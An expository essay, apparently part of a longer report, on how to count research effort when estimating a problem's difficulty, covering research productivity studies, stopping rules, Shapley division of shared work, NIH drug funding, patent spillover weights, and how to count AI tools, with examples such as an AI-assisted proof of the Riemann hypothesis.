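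A wider count can make the fall larger or smaller. For Moore's Law, the broad measures give a larger fall than the narrow ones. For cancer, counting all publications instead of only clinical trials reduces the fall in years of life saved per publication from a factor of 4.8 to 1.2, because the number of trials grew much faster than the number of publications. As in the calculations with a neighbouring field, the effect depends on whether the added work grew faster or slower than the rest.

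### Can help from other fields explain the decline?

All these measures leave out some useful work. For example, an advance in a distant branch of materials science might improve computer chips without any semiconductor firm having paid for it. Economists call this a spillover. Bloom and colleagues argue that spillovers can't produce the decline in productivity they find, because unmeasured help from outside would make chip researchers appear to achieve more per person than they really do.

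This argument holds only if spillovers were no larger at the start of the period than at the end, as Bloom and colleagues note in a footnote. If chip researchers had a lot of outside help in 1971 and little in 2014, their own productivity would have fallen less than the data suggest. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that this happened.

If outside research supplied half of the 35% annual growth in 1971 and none in 2014, the productivity of chip researchers would still have fallen ninefold. For their productivity not to have fallen at all, outside research would have had to supply about 33 of the 35 percentage points in 1971 and none in 2014.

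But an effort count adds the outside work to the total instead of subtracting its results from the growth. Suppose the useful outside work stayed constant at nine times the industry's own 1971 effort. As the industry's own effort rose from 1 unit to 18, total effort rose from 10 to 27, and the productivity of all the work together fell by a factor of 2.7. It would have fallen 18-fold only if the outside work had also grown 18-fold.

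So the argument supports the claim that productivity fell much better than it supports any estimate of how far. Productivity fell as long as useful outside work did not shrink a great deal, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how fast that work grew. Duplication adds to the uncertainty, because if researchers often repeat each other's work, doubling their number may produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues test a version in which ideas depend on the number of researchers raised to the power of three quarters, which would reduce the 18-fold fall to about ninefold.

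Counting a whole economy includes spillovers between its industries. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold and its productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Davidson's 4.3% growth rate for researchers comes from this series. The count still omits foreign research and includes spending on films, books and music. The starting decade also matters. Productivity fell by a factor of 8 from the 1960s to the 2000s, but only 1.7 from the 1980s to the 2000s. The shorter period explains only part of this difference, because the average yearly decline was also smaller, at under 3% compared with about 5% over the longer periods.

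### Challenges to the economic results

The published version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), keeps the 18-fold figure for chips. Other evidence mostly supports the finding that progress takes more research than it used to. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the results for several technologies alongside other studies, and the blog Nintil describes a 2020 follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States.

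The main disagreement is about how to measure ideas. Bloom and colleagues treat each idea as a constant percentage improvement, and acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. This choice greatly affects the result. With a doubling every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. Measured by transistors added to each chip per researcher, productivity rose more than 160,000-fold. A percentage makes more sense for an economist interested in steady growth, but it doesn't apply to a mathematical theorem, which has no growth rate.

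Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the conclusion that research productivity has fallen, using patents as the measure. They followed American firms over 45 years and found that patents per researcher had increased, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The firms' growth had weakened mainly for reasons unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms also file them to block competitors. But the link between patents and growth stayed fairly stable, so part of the apparent fall in research productivity may come from other influences on firms' growth. No rule about which research effort to count could correct for those influences.

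These disputes affect whether Bloom's figures can be used as evidence that problems in general become harder. Reporting narrow and broad counts side by side is still useful, because it shows whether a conclusion depends on which work is counted.

### Which stopping rules can be defended?

A cut-off date is the easiest rule to apply, and it works for both open and solved problems. But it can remove much more of one kind of contribution than another. In Hindsight, the number of events was already falling for periods more than about five years before a system's development, so a slightly longer window would probably have added few events of the kind it mostly found. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before an innovation, so the same window would have removed most of it.

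A cut-off date is therefore reasonable if contributions have become rare by the time the tracing reaches it. This needs checking for each kind of work, and a decline can be misleading when the evidence comes from interviews, because people forget and files disappear. The cut-off should usually be a set number of years before each solution rather than a calendar year. With a cut-off of 1945, for example, a problem solved in 1960 would have a 15-year window, while one solved in 1990 would have a 45-year window.

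Counting only the change from a baseline measures how much extra work a solution took, given what people already knew. This suits a new version of a missile or a doubling of chip density. It also suits many funding decisions, since existing theorems and published data can be used at no extra cost. It can't measure the full effort behind an invention with no predecessor, or behind a solution in a field that would first have to build its own knowledge.

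For an open problem, the baseline should be an event that changed the task. Ribet's theorem was one, because it turned Fermat's problem into a question about modularity. Choosing a recent baseline without such a reason makes a problem look much easier than it is. With a ceiling a thousand times the effort so far, another ten researcher-years have a 0.14% chance of success after 1,000 researcher-years of failure. Resetting the count to 10, and therefore the ceiling to 10,000, raises the chance to 10%. Comparisons with solved problems also have to start from similar baselines, such as the last major reformulation of each problem.

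A cut-off in relevance comes closest to what an effort count is meant to measure, but it only works if relevance falls quickly enough as one goes back. Suppose each paper leads to k earlier papers that nobody has counted yet, and each of these has a fraction r of the relevance of the paper that cites it. If every paper took the same effort and the newest generation counts as 1, the total is

1 + kr + (kr)² + (kr)³ + … = 1 / (1 − kr)

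provided that kr is less than 1. The surfactant papers cited about 17 different papers for each paper in the newest generation. If r is 1/34, then kr is 0.5 and the total is 2. Four generations capture 94% of that, so it hardly matters if the tracing stops there. If r is 1/17, every generation adds as much as the one before, and the total depends entirely on where the tracing stops. In practice the literature becomes smaller as one goes back, so the sum can't grow forever, but it could still become many times larger than the first few generations.

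Nobody has measured r, and it probably differs between fields. A practical way to test a cut-off is to add one more generation or neighbouring field and see how much the total changes. If the change is small, the cut-off is defensible even though its exact position is arbitrary. If the change is large, as it may be for surfactant, it is more honest to report a range of totals than a single figure.

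Relevance weights for open problems also have to be set without knowing the solution. Bloom's patent shares allow this, because a firm's patents are public whether or not its research succeeds. But they measure the subject of the research, not its usefulness, so they give no weight to a materials scientist in a distant field whose discovery later improves a chip. Grant and colleagues suggest tracing citations forwards from early research instead of backwards from successful treatments. This would also pick up work that led nowhere, and could eventually show how often research in one field becomes useful to another. A forecaster could then base a relevance weight on the field's whole record, not only on the contributions that succeeded.

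## How should shared work be divided among the problems it serves?

How to divide shared work depends on whether the purpose is to share out credit or to measure difficulty. If the purpose is to credit each problem with a fair share of past effort, the shares must add up to the total effort. Measures of difficulty don't have to add up to anything, because knowledge is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use a theorem without using it up. If two problems both need the whole of a theory, half of it might not have been enough to solve either.

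### One theory and two problems

Suppose mathematicians spend 90 researcher-years building a theory. Two problems need it, and each takes another 10 researcher-years of direct effort, which makes 110 in all. Counting the theory in full for each problem gives 100 each, and these figures add up to 200 because they include the theory twice. Dividing the theory equally gives 55 each, which add up to the correct total of 110. Counting only direct effort gives 10 each and leaves out the theory.

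Another option is to count the theory towards whichever problem used it first. If A came first, the effort spent on A is 100 and the effort spent on B is 10. This adds up to 110 too, but it depends on the order of events. If work on B had finished a month before work on A, the two figures would be swapped, although neither problem would have been any harder or easier.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that removes this dependence on order. The Shapley value is the average of what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could arrive. Here there are only two orders. A adds 100 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is

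(100 + 10) / 2 = 55

The same is true of B. The result matches equal division because the two problems need the theory equally. If n problems all needed the whole theory, each would come first in 1/n of the orders, and its share would be 10 + 90/n.

The two methods differ when one problem needs less of the theory than the other. Suppose A needs only part of it, and rebuilding that part would take 40. A's replacement cost is then 50, including its direct effort. Equal division assigns A 55, which is more than A would have needed without B. Under the Shapley value, if A comes first, it adds 50, and B then adds 60 (the remaining 50 of the theory plus 10 of its own). If B comes first, it adds 100, and A then adds 10. The averages are 30 for A and 80 for B. The two problems split the 40 that both of them use, and the other 50 is assigned to B alone.

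The same averaging can divide credit among the contributors to a single result. In the removal tests on AlphaFold 2, the BFD sequence database added 5.4 points of accuracy without the MGnify database and 0.4 with it, so its share is the average, 2.9 points. MGnify's share is 3.2, and the two shares add up to the 6.1 points that the system lost when both were removed.

### Which rule suits an estimate of difficulty?

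Each rule gives a sensible answer to a different question.

| Rule | Question it answers | Effort for A |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | How much work does the solution rest on? | 100 |
| Equal division | What is each user's share of the bill, if all users pay the same? | 55 |
| Shapley value | What is a fair share, given what each user needs? | 55, or 30 if A needs only part of the theory |
| Direct effort only | How much work does the problem take once the theory exists? | 10 |
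| First user pays | How much new work did the solution need at the time? | 100 or 10 |
| Replacement cost | What would the solution have cost if nobody else had wanted the theory? | 50, if A needs only part of the theory |

Equal division and the Shapley value are both poor measures of difficulty, because a problem's share falls whenever somebody finds another use for the theory. Each problem's total is 55 if two problems need all of the theory, 19 if ten do, and 10.9 if a hundred do, although A is equally hard in every case. A general-purpose tool with thousands of uses would add almost nothing to any one problem's total, even if none of the problems could be solved without it.

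Division also makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose a third problem, C, needs the whole theory and is still open after 8 researcher-years of direct effort. With three users, each problem's share of the theory is 30, so the count for C is 38. Adding C also lowers A's total from 55 to 40, so C has had 95% of the effort that A needed. Comparing C with A's old total would give only 69%. Anyone who divides shared work therefore has to recalculate the totals for solved problems whenever the list of users changes. The full count gives 98 for C and 100 for A, however many other uses the theory has.

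For a problem whose theory doesn't exist yet, replacement cost comes closest to what a difficulty estimate should measure. It leaves out the 50 researcher-years of theory that A never needed, and it doesn't depend on which other problems benefit. However, it relies on hindsight. People can rebuild the right part in 40 researcher-years only if they know which part it is, as the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem did, and the original mathematicians may have had to develop the whole theory to find out. It is safer to treat the replacement cost of 50 as a lower limit and the full count of 100 as an upper limit, and to add other people's failed attempts to both.

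If the theory already exists, the useful figure is direct effort only, compared with solved problems from a similar baseline.

Replacement costs don't account for the work people actually did. If B could also have been solved with its own theory, requiring 40 researcher-years, solving the two problems separately would have taken 100 researcher-years, less than the 110 that people spent. The general theory would have saved work only if a third problem had used it. Solving all three separately would have taken 150 researcher-years, compared with 120 using the shared theory.

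### Public money behind new drugs

Drug development is much like this example. Most drugs act on a target, a particular molecule in the body (usually a protein). Research on a target can help with every drug that acts on it.

Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, estimated how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, spent on research behind 356 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2010 and 2019. The researchers searched a database of medical publications for the name of each drug and each target, then used NIH records to find the grants behind those publications. For each grant, they counted the cost of the years in which it produced a relevant paper. They classed a paper as basic research if it came up in a search for a target but not in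 a search for a drug.

They found $187 billion of NIH funding, 83% of it for research on targets. The NIH had supported research related to all but two of the drugs, a laxative and a drug that binds to metals.

By the time the first drug for a new target reached the market, the NIH had spent an average of $1,344.6 million on research into that target. Adding $51.8 million for research on the drug itself and $75.4 million for clinical trials of other candidates that failed gives $1,471.8 million per drug. But a separate catalogue lists 1,467 approved products for 515 targets, or 2.85 per target. Dividing the cost of the target research by 2.85 reduces it to $471.8 million per drug, and the total to $599.0 million.

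| Treatment of target research | NIH cost per drug ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Counted in full for every drug | 1,471.8 |
| Divided among 2.85 drugs | 599.0 |
| Charged to the first drug | 1,471.8 for the first, 127.2 for each later one |
| Left out | 127.2 |

Charging all the target research to the first drug gives the same average as dividing it equally, $599.0 million, because both rules count the research once. Counting it in full for every drug overstates the total. For all 356 drugs, the full averages for target research and research on the drug itself would add up to about $497 billion, more than two and a half times what Galkina Cleary and colleagues found.

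They wanted to compare public and industry investment as a basis for discussing how the two sides should share the returns. Division makes sense here because the question is about credit, and it changes the comparison a great deal. One estimate puts average industry spending at about $1.5 billion per drug, including failures. The undivided NIH figure is almost the same, while the divided figure is 40% of the industry estimate.

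The right figure for a difficulty estimate depends on the starting point. The full $1,471.8 million is more relevant to a drug for a target that nobody has studied, and the $127.2 million is more relevant to another drug for a familiar target. The industry's own spending is additional in both cases.

The number of users is also partly a matter of choice. The sample's 336 drugs acted on 217 known targets, or about 1.55 drugs per target, and dividing by that number would give $996 million per drug. If companies eventually develop five drugs for each target, the figure will drop to about $396 million, even though the original research cost the same.

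Dividing by the number of drugs doesn't deal with every kind of sharing. A single grant can support research on several targets, and the researchers removed duplicates separately in each calculation, so the same year of funding can count in full towards more than one target. Like the earlier tracing studies, this one started from successes. Its allowance for failure covers only clinical trials and leaves out research on targets that never led to an approved drug. That research may have cost a lot.

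*Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (Zhou, Jackson and Ledley, 2023) used wider rules and found $247.3 billion of NIH funding, about a third more. It added 31 drugs, mostly ones that act on microbes, and counted spending after a drug's first approval. Target research still made up 85% of the total. An effort count should leave out spending after approval because it can't have helped to get the drug approved, though it may belong in a study of public investment.

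A much narrower rule would give credit only for research that led to patents. Ledley and Galkina Cleary (2023), in *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*, looked at 313 of the drugs and found about $164 billion of related NIH funding. Only 0.6% of it went to projects that also produced patents protecting those drugs from competition. Patents help decide who has legal rights over a drug, but they would be a very poor basis for counting effort because more than 99% of the funding would be left out.

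### Estimating relevance weights from patents

Equal division assumes that every user needs the shared work to the same extent. Economists have tried to estimate from data how much one firm's research actually helps another. Many of them use a measure of technological closeness that Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986. It starts with a list for each firm of the share of its patents in each technology class (a recent version has 426 classes). If Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the lists for firms i and j, their closeness is

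TECHᵢⱼ = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|)

The numerator multiplies the two firms' shares in each class and adds up the results. Each term in the denominator is the length of one firm's list of shares, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Closeness is 1 if both firms spread their patents over the classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. A firm with half its patents in each of two classes has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm with all its patents in one of them.

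The next step is to add up the research of all other firms, weighted by closeness:

poolᵢ = Σ TECHᵢⱼ × Gⱼ

where Gⱼ is the research that firm j has built up from past spending. Suppose one firm has a closeness of 0.71 and $100 million of past research, and another has a closeness of 0.06 and $1 billion. They add $71 million and $60 million to the pool, so the large, distant firm contributes almost as much as the small, close one.

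The pool is an effort count in which closeness serves as the relevance weight. But closeness only shows that two firms work on similar subjects, and it remains to find out whether one benefits from the other's research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tested this by checking whether firms did better when their pools grew. (Nicholas Bloom also worked on the study of Moore's Law.)

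A competitor's research can provide a firm with useful knowledge but also take away its customers. To separate these effects, Bloom and colleagues built a second measure of closeness between firms, based on the industries in which they sell. Their earlier draft, *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (2010), gives the example of IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola. All four worked with similar technology, but IBM competed with Apple in personal computers, while Intel competed with Motorola in semiconductors. Competition between IBM and Intel is therefore unlikely to obscure any benefit Intel gets from IBM's research.

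Another complication is that a scientific discovery can lead all the firms in an area to do more research and become more productive, even if they learn nothing from each other. The team therefore also used changes in American tax credits for research, which affect a firm's research spending for reasons unrelated to new discoveries.

They concluded that research returns at least twice as much to the economy as a whole as to the firm paying for it. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) gives their estimates as 55.0% for the economy and 20.7% for the firm. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data from 2001 to 2015 and estimated 58% and 14%.

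These returns are more useful for assigning credit than for estimating difficulty, because they measure how much one firm's research helps everybody. An effort count needs to know how much everybody's research helps with one problem. The equations behind the returns come closer to this. In the 2013 results, a 1% larger pool went with 0.191% higher sales for the same labour and capital, and 1% more of the firm's own research went with 0.043%. The average pool was about 42 times as large as the average firm's own research. At those averages, a dollar in the pool was therefore worth about 11 cents of the firm's own research:

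(0.191 / 0.043) / 42 ≈ 0.11

At the median values, the pool was 700 times as large as the firm's own research, and the same calculation gives about 0.6 cents. The same equation therefore gives relevance weights of 0.11 and 0.006, depending on the size of the firm. The weight varies because the equation multiplies the two kinds of research, as the earlier square-root example did, so the value of one relative to the other depends on how much there is of each.

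The results also depend on what the economists measure. When Lucking and colleagues used tax changes to isolate the effect of the pool, the estimate fell by two thirds for firms' market value but rose slightly for productivity. Okumura shows that the accounting method matters too. With the same estimates of knowledge spillovers, the return to the economy is 6.24 times the firm's own return under Okumura's method and 2.62 times under the older one. Most of the difference comes from the firm's own return, because the older method credits the firm with the output that its rivals lose.

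Jaffe's formula also gives no weight to research in a different patent class, however closely related, which limits its use for counting effort. Bloom and colleagues developed an alternative that treats two classes as close if the same firms often hold patents in both. In the data of Lucking and colleagues, using this alternative raised the estimated effect of the pool on market value by about 60%, and on productivity by 14%. But it still relies on combinations of classes that are already common. In a forecast for protein structure prediction, a measure of this kind would probably have given very little weight to deep learning, which structural biologists were slow to adopt.

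### How much one field depends on another

Citations between patents can provide weights for whole fields. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, divided nearly ten million American patents into about 650 fields. Their measure of how much field i depends on field j is the share of i's citations that go to j, which they call Wᵢⱼ. In their model, the long-run growth rate of a field is

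gᵢ = aᵢ + β × Σ Wᵢⱼ gⱼ

Here aᵢ reflects growth in the field's own research effort, and β measures how strongly growth in the cited fields carries over. The sum includes the field itself, because most fields build on their own earlier patents. Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten.

Suppose half of a field's citations go to its own patents and 30% go to one neighbour. If the neighbour's growth rate rises by 10 percentage points and nothing else changes, the field's growth rate will rise by 4.4 to 5.3 points. This is useful for counting effort, where growth matters more than absolute size.

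To test the model, Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data up to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field from 2003 to 2017. The average percentage error was 20 points lower than for forecasts that treated each field separately, and 28 points lower when they gave the model the actual growth of the neighbouring fields. They also found that a field's growth correlated with that of the fields it cited, and that this correlation vanished when they shuffled the citation links at random. The links therefore contain information about a field's growth, although two fields might also grow together because both have started to use the same new instrument.

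Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, found a similar pattern in 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012. When innovation increased in the industries that an industry cited, the citing industry tended to produce more patents and grow faster. Hötte counted a cited industry only if it received at least 5% of the citations, and then counted all its patents. This rule works for detecting a general pattern but would be crude for counting effort, because an industry with 5% of the citations would count in full and one with 4% would not count at all.

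Hötte also points out that a patent citation doesn't necessarily mean knowledge passed from one inventor to another. Patents have to cite earlier inventions for legal reasons, partly to mark the limits of what is new, so an inventor may never have read a patent the application cites. Citations are better evidence that two technologies are related than that one needed the other.

### Why an average may not fit a single problem

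All these estimates are averages over many firms or fields, and the variation around them is large. In their 2010 draft, Bloom and colleagues report very different returns in computers, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications. They also found that smaller firms generated less benefit for others, because they tended to work in technological niches with few other firms. Pichler and colleagues found that using the links between fields improved the average forecast for only 63% of fields when the future growth of neighbouring fields was unknown.

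According to *Close to you?*, a study of patent-based measures, closeness is both biased and imprecise when it is measured from only a few patents. Suppose two firms both divide their research equally between the same two classes, so their true closeness is 1. If each firm has only one patent, the measured closeness will be 1 if the patents fall in the same class and 0 if they don't. Each outcome is equally likely, so the average measurement is 0.5. There are usually far fewer records of work on a single problem than of a large firm's research, and an unsolved conjecture may have no patents.

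A regression also estimates the effect of slightly more or less outside research. It doesn't show what would have happened without a whole body of work. A few more solved protein structures might have changed AlphaFold 2's accuracy very little, even though it depended on the whole archive of structures.

The biggest difficulty is that a problem may need one particular piece of outside work completely and the rest not at all. In the earlier example with a large neighbouring field, 1,000 researcher-years of direct effort and 100,000 of adjacent effort at a weight of 0.02 gave a total of 3,000. Suppose there are fifty such problems, and one needs all the adjacent work while the other 49 need none. The average weight is still 0.02, but the correct count is 101,000 for the first problem and 1,000 for each of the others, so 3,000 is wrong for all fifty.

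A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of problem this is should average the chances of success instead of the counts. With the same growth rates and ceiling as in the earlier example, the chance of a solution is 10.0% for each of the 49 problems and 2.7% for the exception, so the average is 9.9%. Using the average weight gives 5.5%. Finding out whether specialists on this problem use the neighbouring field's results would therefore help more than estimating the average weight more precisely.

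## How should computers and AI systems be counted when they help to solve a problem?

When estimating a problem's difficulty, it is usually best to count a tool by how much it speeds up the people who use it, and to leave out the effort spent inventing it. The relevance weights that economists estimate from patents don't suit computers or AI systems very well, because these tools contribute nothing to a problem until somebody applies them, and then they may contribute a great deal.

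Economists call the most widely useful tools general-purpose technologies. In *General purpose technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes research in those industries more productive. Of these features, only the last matters for an effort count. A chemist with a faster computer may get more out of a year's work, as structural biologists did with deep learning, even though the computer doesn't discover a drug itself.

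Users also improve the tool. When mathematicians write a proof in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, they can add the proof's lemmas to a shared library. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean therefore becomes easier and faster to use as more researchers adopt it. This makes it hard to separate the effort of developing such a tool from the effort of using it.

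### Multiplying effort or lowering the requirement

Suppose again that people have spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem and that its largest plausible difficulty is 1,000,000. Another 100 researcher-years have a 1.4% chance of solving it. Now suppose a new tool makes each of those 100 years worth 20 years of unaided work.

One way to count the tool is to multiply the effort of the people who use it. The 100 years then count as 2,000, the total rises from 1,000 to 3,000, and the chance of a solution is 15.9%.

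The other way is to leave their years as they are and lower the effort that the problem requires. With the tool, a problem that needed at most 1,000,000 researcher-years needs at most 50,000. The 1,000 years of past work must also be counted as 50, because people with the tool could repeat that work in 50 years. The total then rises from 50 to 150, and the chance is again 15.9%.

| Method | Count now | Count later | Ceiling | Chance of a solution |
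|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000,000 | 1.4% |
| Multiply the new effort | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 15.9% |
| Lower the requirement | 50 | 150 | 50,000 | 15.9% |
| Mistake: lower only the ceiling | 1,000 | 1,100 | 50,000 | 2.4% |
| Mistake: multiply and lower the ceiling | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50,000 | 28.1% |
| Mistake: multiply and add the development cost | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 30.1% |

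The total in the last row includes the 5,000 researcher-years it took to build the tool. This counts the tool's help twice, because multiplying the 100 years of work to get 2,000 already accounts for it. The people who built the tool were not trying to solve this problem, and their work contributed to it only through that multiplication.

A forecaster could count the 5,000 years as adjacent effort instead of using a multiplier. A relevance weight of 0.38 would give the same 1,900 extra years. But the weight would have to double if people spent 200 years using the tool, and fall to zero if nobody used it, so the multiplier is easier to work with.

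Someone estimating how much work went into a solution, rather than how hard the problem was, can add all or part of the 5,000 years of development to the 1,100 years that people actually worked on the problem. They should then leave out the multiplier.

The factor of 20 is hard to measure, and people often estimate it from the tasks a tool does best. If the tool makes half the work 20 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, each researcher-year counts as only 1.9 unaided years, and the chance of a solution is 2.5%. Even if the tool speeds up nine tenths of the work by the same factor, each year counts as 6.9 unaided years, and the chance is 7.6%.

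### What failure without the tool shows

Both methods assume that the tool only makes people faster. If so, past failure still counts fully as evidence that the problem is hard, because it rules out every solution that people with the tool could have reached in 50 years.

A tool can also make possible an approach that nobody could try before, in which case the old failures may be nearly irrelevant. If they are completely irrelevant, the forecaster has to start again. With a log-uniform prior between 1 and 50,000 tool-assisted years, the chance of success in the first 100 of those years is 42.6%. A forecaster who thought total irrelevance and a pure speed-up equally likely would put the chance at about 29%.

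The four-colour theorem is an early example of both effects. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, and Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that turned out to have a gap. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof with the help of a computer.

To prove that four colours are enough for any map, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand small arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that none of them could appear in it, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could always be adapted to include the arrangement. So no map needs five colours.

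The checking took more than 1,000 hours of computer time. If the machine did a million simple steps a second and a person could do one every ten seconds, the same steps would have taken about five million working years by hand. A forecaster who counted in unaided years with a ceiling of 1,000,000 would have ruled this proof out. People would have found ways to skip many of the steps, so the five-million-year estimate is too high, but probably not by enough to make the hand calculation practical.

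Earlier direct effort still mattered a great deal. Kempe's flawed proof contained an early form of the method, and by the 1960s Heinrich Heesch had worked out much of the strategy but lacked computing time. Computers were useful only once there was a finite list of cases to check. By about 1970, a century of failure was therefore weak evidence against Heesch's approach. A forecaster would have done better to ask how long the list was and when computers would be fast enough to check it.

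### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all these points lie on a single line, except for some that are easy to find. If this is true, it gives a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs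 checked every step.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, starting with an argument that OpenAI had just published. Alpöge noticed a useful similarity to an older proof of a related theorem and steered the work towards a promising setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

If Alpöge worked on it full time for those 41 days, the direct human effort was about 0.11 researcher-years. That figure leaves out nearly everything else the proof needed. Alpöge had been learning techniques with this problem in mind since student days. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s description of months of expert guidance, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

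Alpöge did not disclose how much computing the work took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, so nobody outside Anthropic can add the running cost. In a comparable case, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at a cost probably in the millions of dollars.

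Different ways of converting this into researcher-years give very different answers. At 2,000 hours a year, 880,000 agent-hours are 440 working years. If the computing cost $5 million, the same money would pay for about 33 researcher-years at $150,000 each. To count effort, we need to know how long people would have taken to make the same progress without the agents, and neither figure measures that. Both figures also leave out the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who, according to Scientific American, originally developed the approach that the agents used.

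*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, though it improved a known result about what fraction of the zeros lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof was finished 14 weeks later. Failing to solve a problem with a tool is better evidence that the problem is hard than failing without it, but not when both the tool and the available ideas are improving this quickly.

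Most forecasts were far too cautious. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and Mowshowitz notes that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still about 2035 just before the announcement. Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of success in one 40-day period. In the log-uniform model, with a ceiling a thousand times the effort so far, that is the chance if total effort grows by about 0.35% in those 40 days, or roughly 3% a year. That might be a fair estimate for human mathematicians working as they always had, but it gives almost no weight to the use of AI.

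### One model and 4,000 problems

The argument at the start of Alpöge's timeline came from a much larger release. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Other reports give slightly different totals. The three manuscripts it withdrew had a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

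How much effort should we count towards each of these problems? Suppose, for illustration, that the model cost $1 billion to develop and each attempt cost $1,000 to run.

| Rule | Charge to each problem on which the model succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full development cost | $1 billion |
| Development cost divided among the 372 successes | $2.7 million |
| Development cost divided among all 4,000 attempts | $250,000 |
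| Running costs of all attempts, divided among the successes | about $10,800 |
| Running cost of its own attempt only | $1,000 |

The first rule counts the model's full $1 billion cost towards each of the 372 problems, for a total of $372 billion. Dividing the cost equally gives the correct total, but each problem's share shrinks whenever people find another use for the model, as happens with any shared work.

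Whether to include the cost of failed attempts depends on the question. Someone who wants to know the average cost of solving a problem with this method should divide the running costs of all 4,000 attempts by the number of successes. The $1,000 figure is too low for that purpose, because nobody knew in advance which attempts would work.

An estimate of an unsolved problem's difficulty should count the cost of the model's failed attempt at it, but not the cost of developing the model. If all the costs are assigned to the solved problems, the other 3,600 or so look as though nobody had tried the model on them. Suppose $10 million has already been spent on a problem with a ceiling of $10 billion. Another $10 million has a 10.0% chance of solving it. Adding the full $1 billion development cost after one failed prompt would cut this chance to 0.4%, which is absurd.

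Counting the failed prompt as $1,000 instead understates the effort. At $150,000 per researcher-year, $1,000 pays for a few days' work, but the model made progress on about 9.3% of the problems. If each problem had a ceiling a thousand times the effort already spent, we would expect to need a 90% increase in that effort to succeed on 9.3% of them. For a problem with 1,000 researcher-years behind it, one prompt would then be equivalent to about 900 more.

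This is a crude way to measure the multiplier, but it uses results instead of prices. It probably overstates the multiplier, because some of the 372 cases were only partial progress. If half of them were complete solutions, a prompt was worth about 380 researcher-years. OpenAI may also have picked problems that suited the model.

With the higher figure, a problem that remained unsolved after its prompt has an effort count of 1,900, and the chance that another 1,000 unaided researcher-years will solve it falls from 10.0% to 6.7%. A second prompt to the same AI model would add much less, since it would probably lead to many of the same approaches. As in Wu's model, a thousand similar failures are weaker evidence than you would expect from their number.

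### Why the length of a proof doesn't measure effort

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that lines of code are a very poor measure of effort, though they might seem more objective than any of these. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which is about 230 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed by machine that it proves exactly the same five theorems. The shorter code did not change the effort that had gone into finding the proof.

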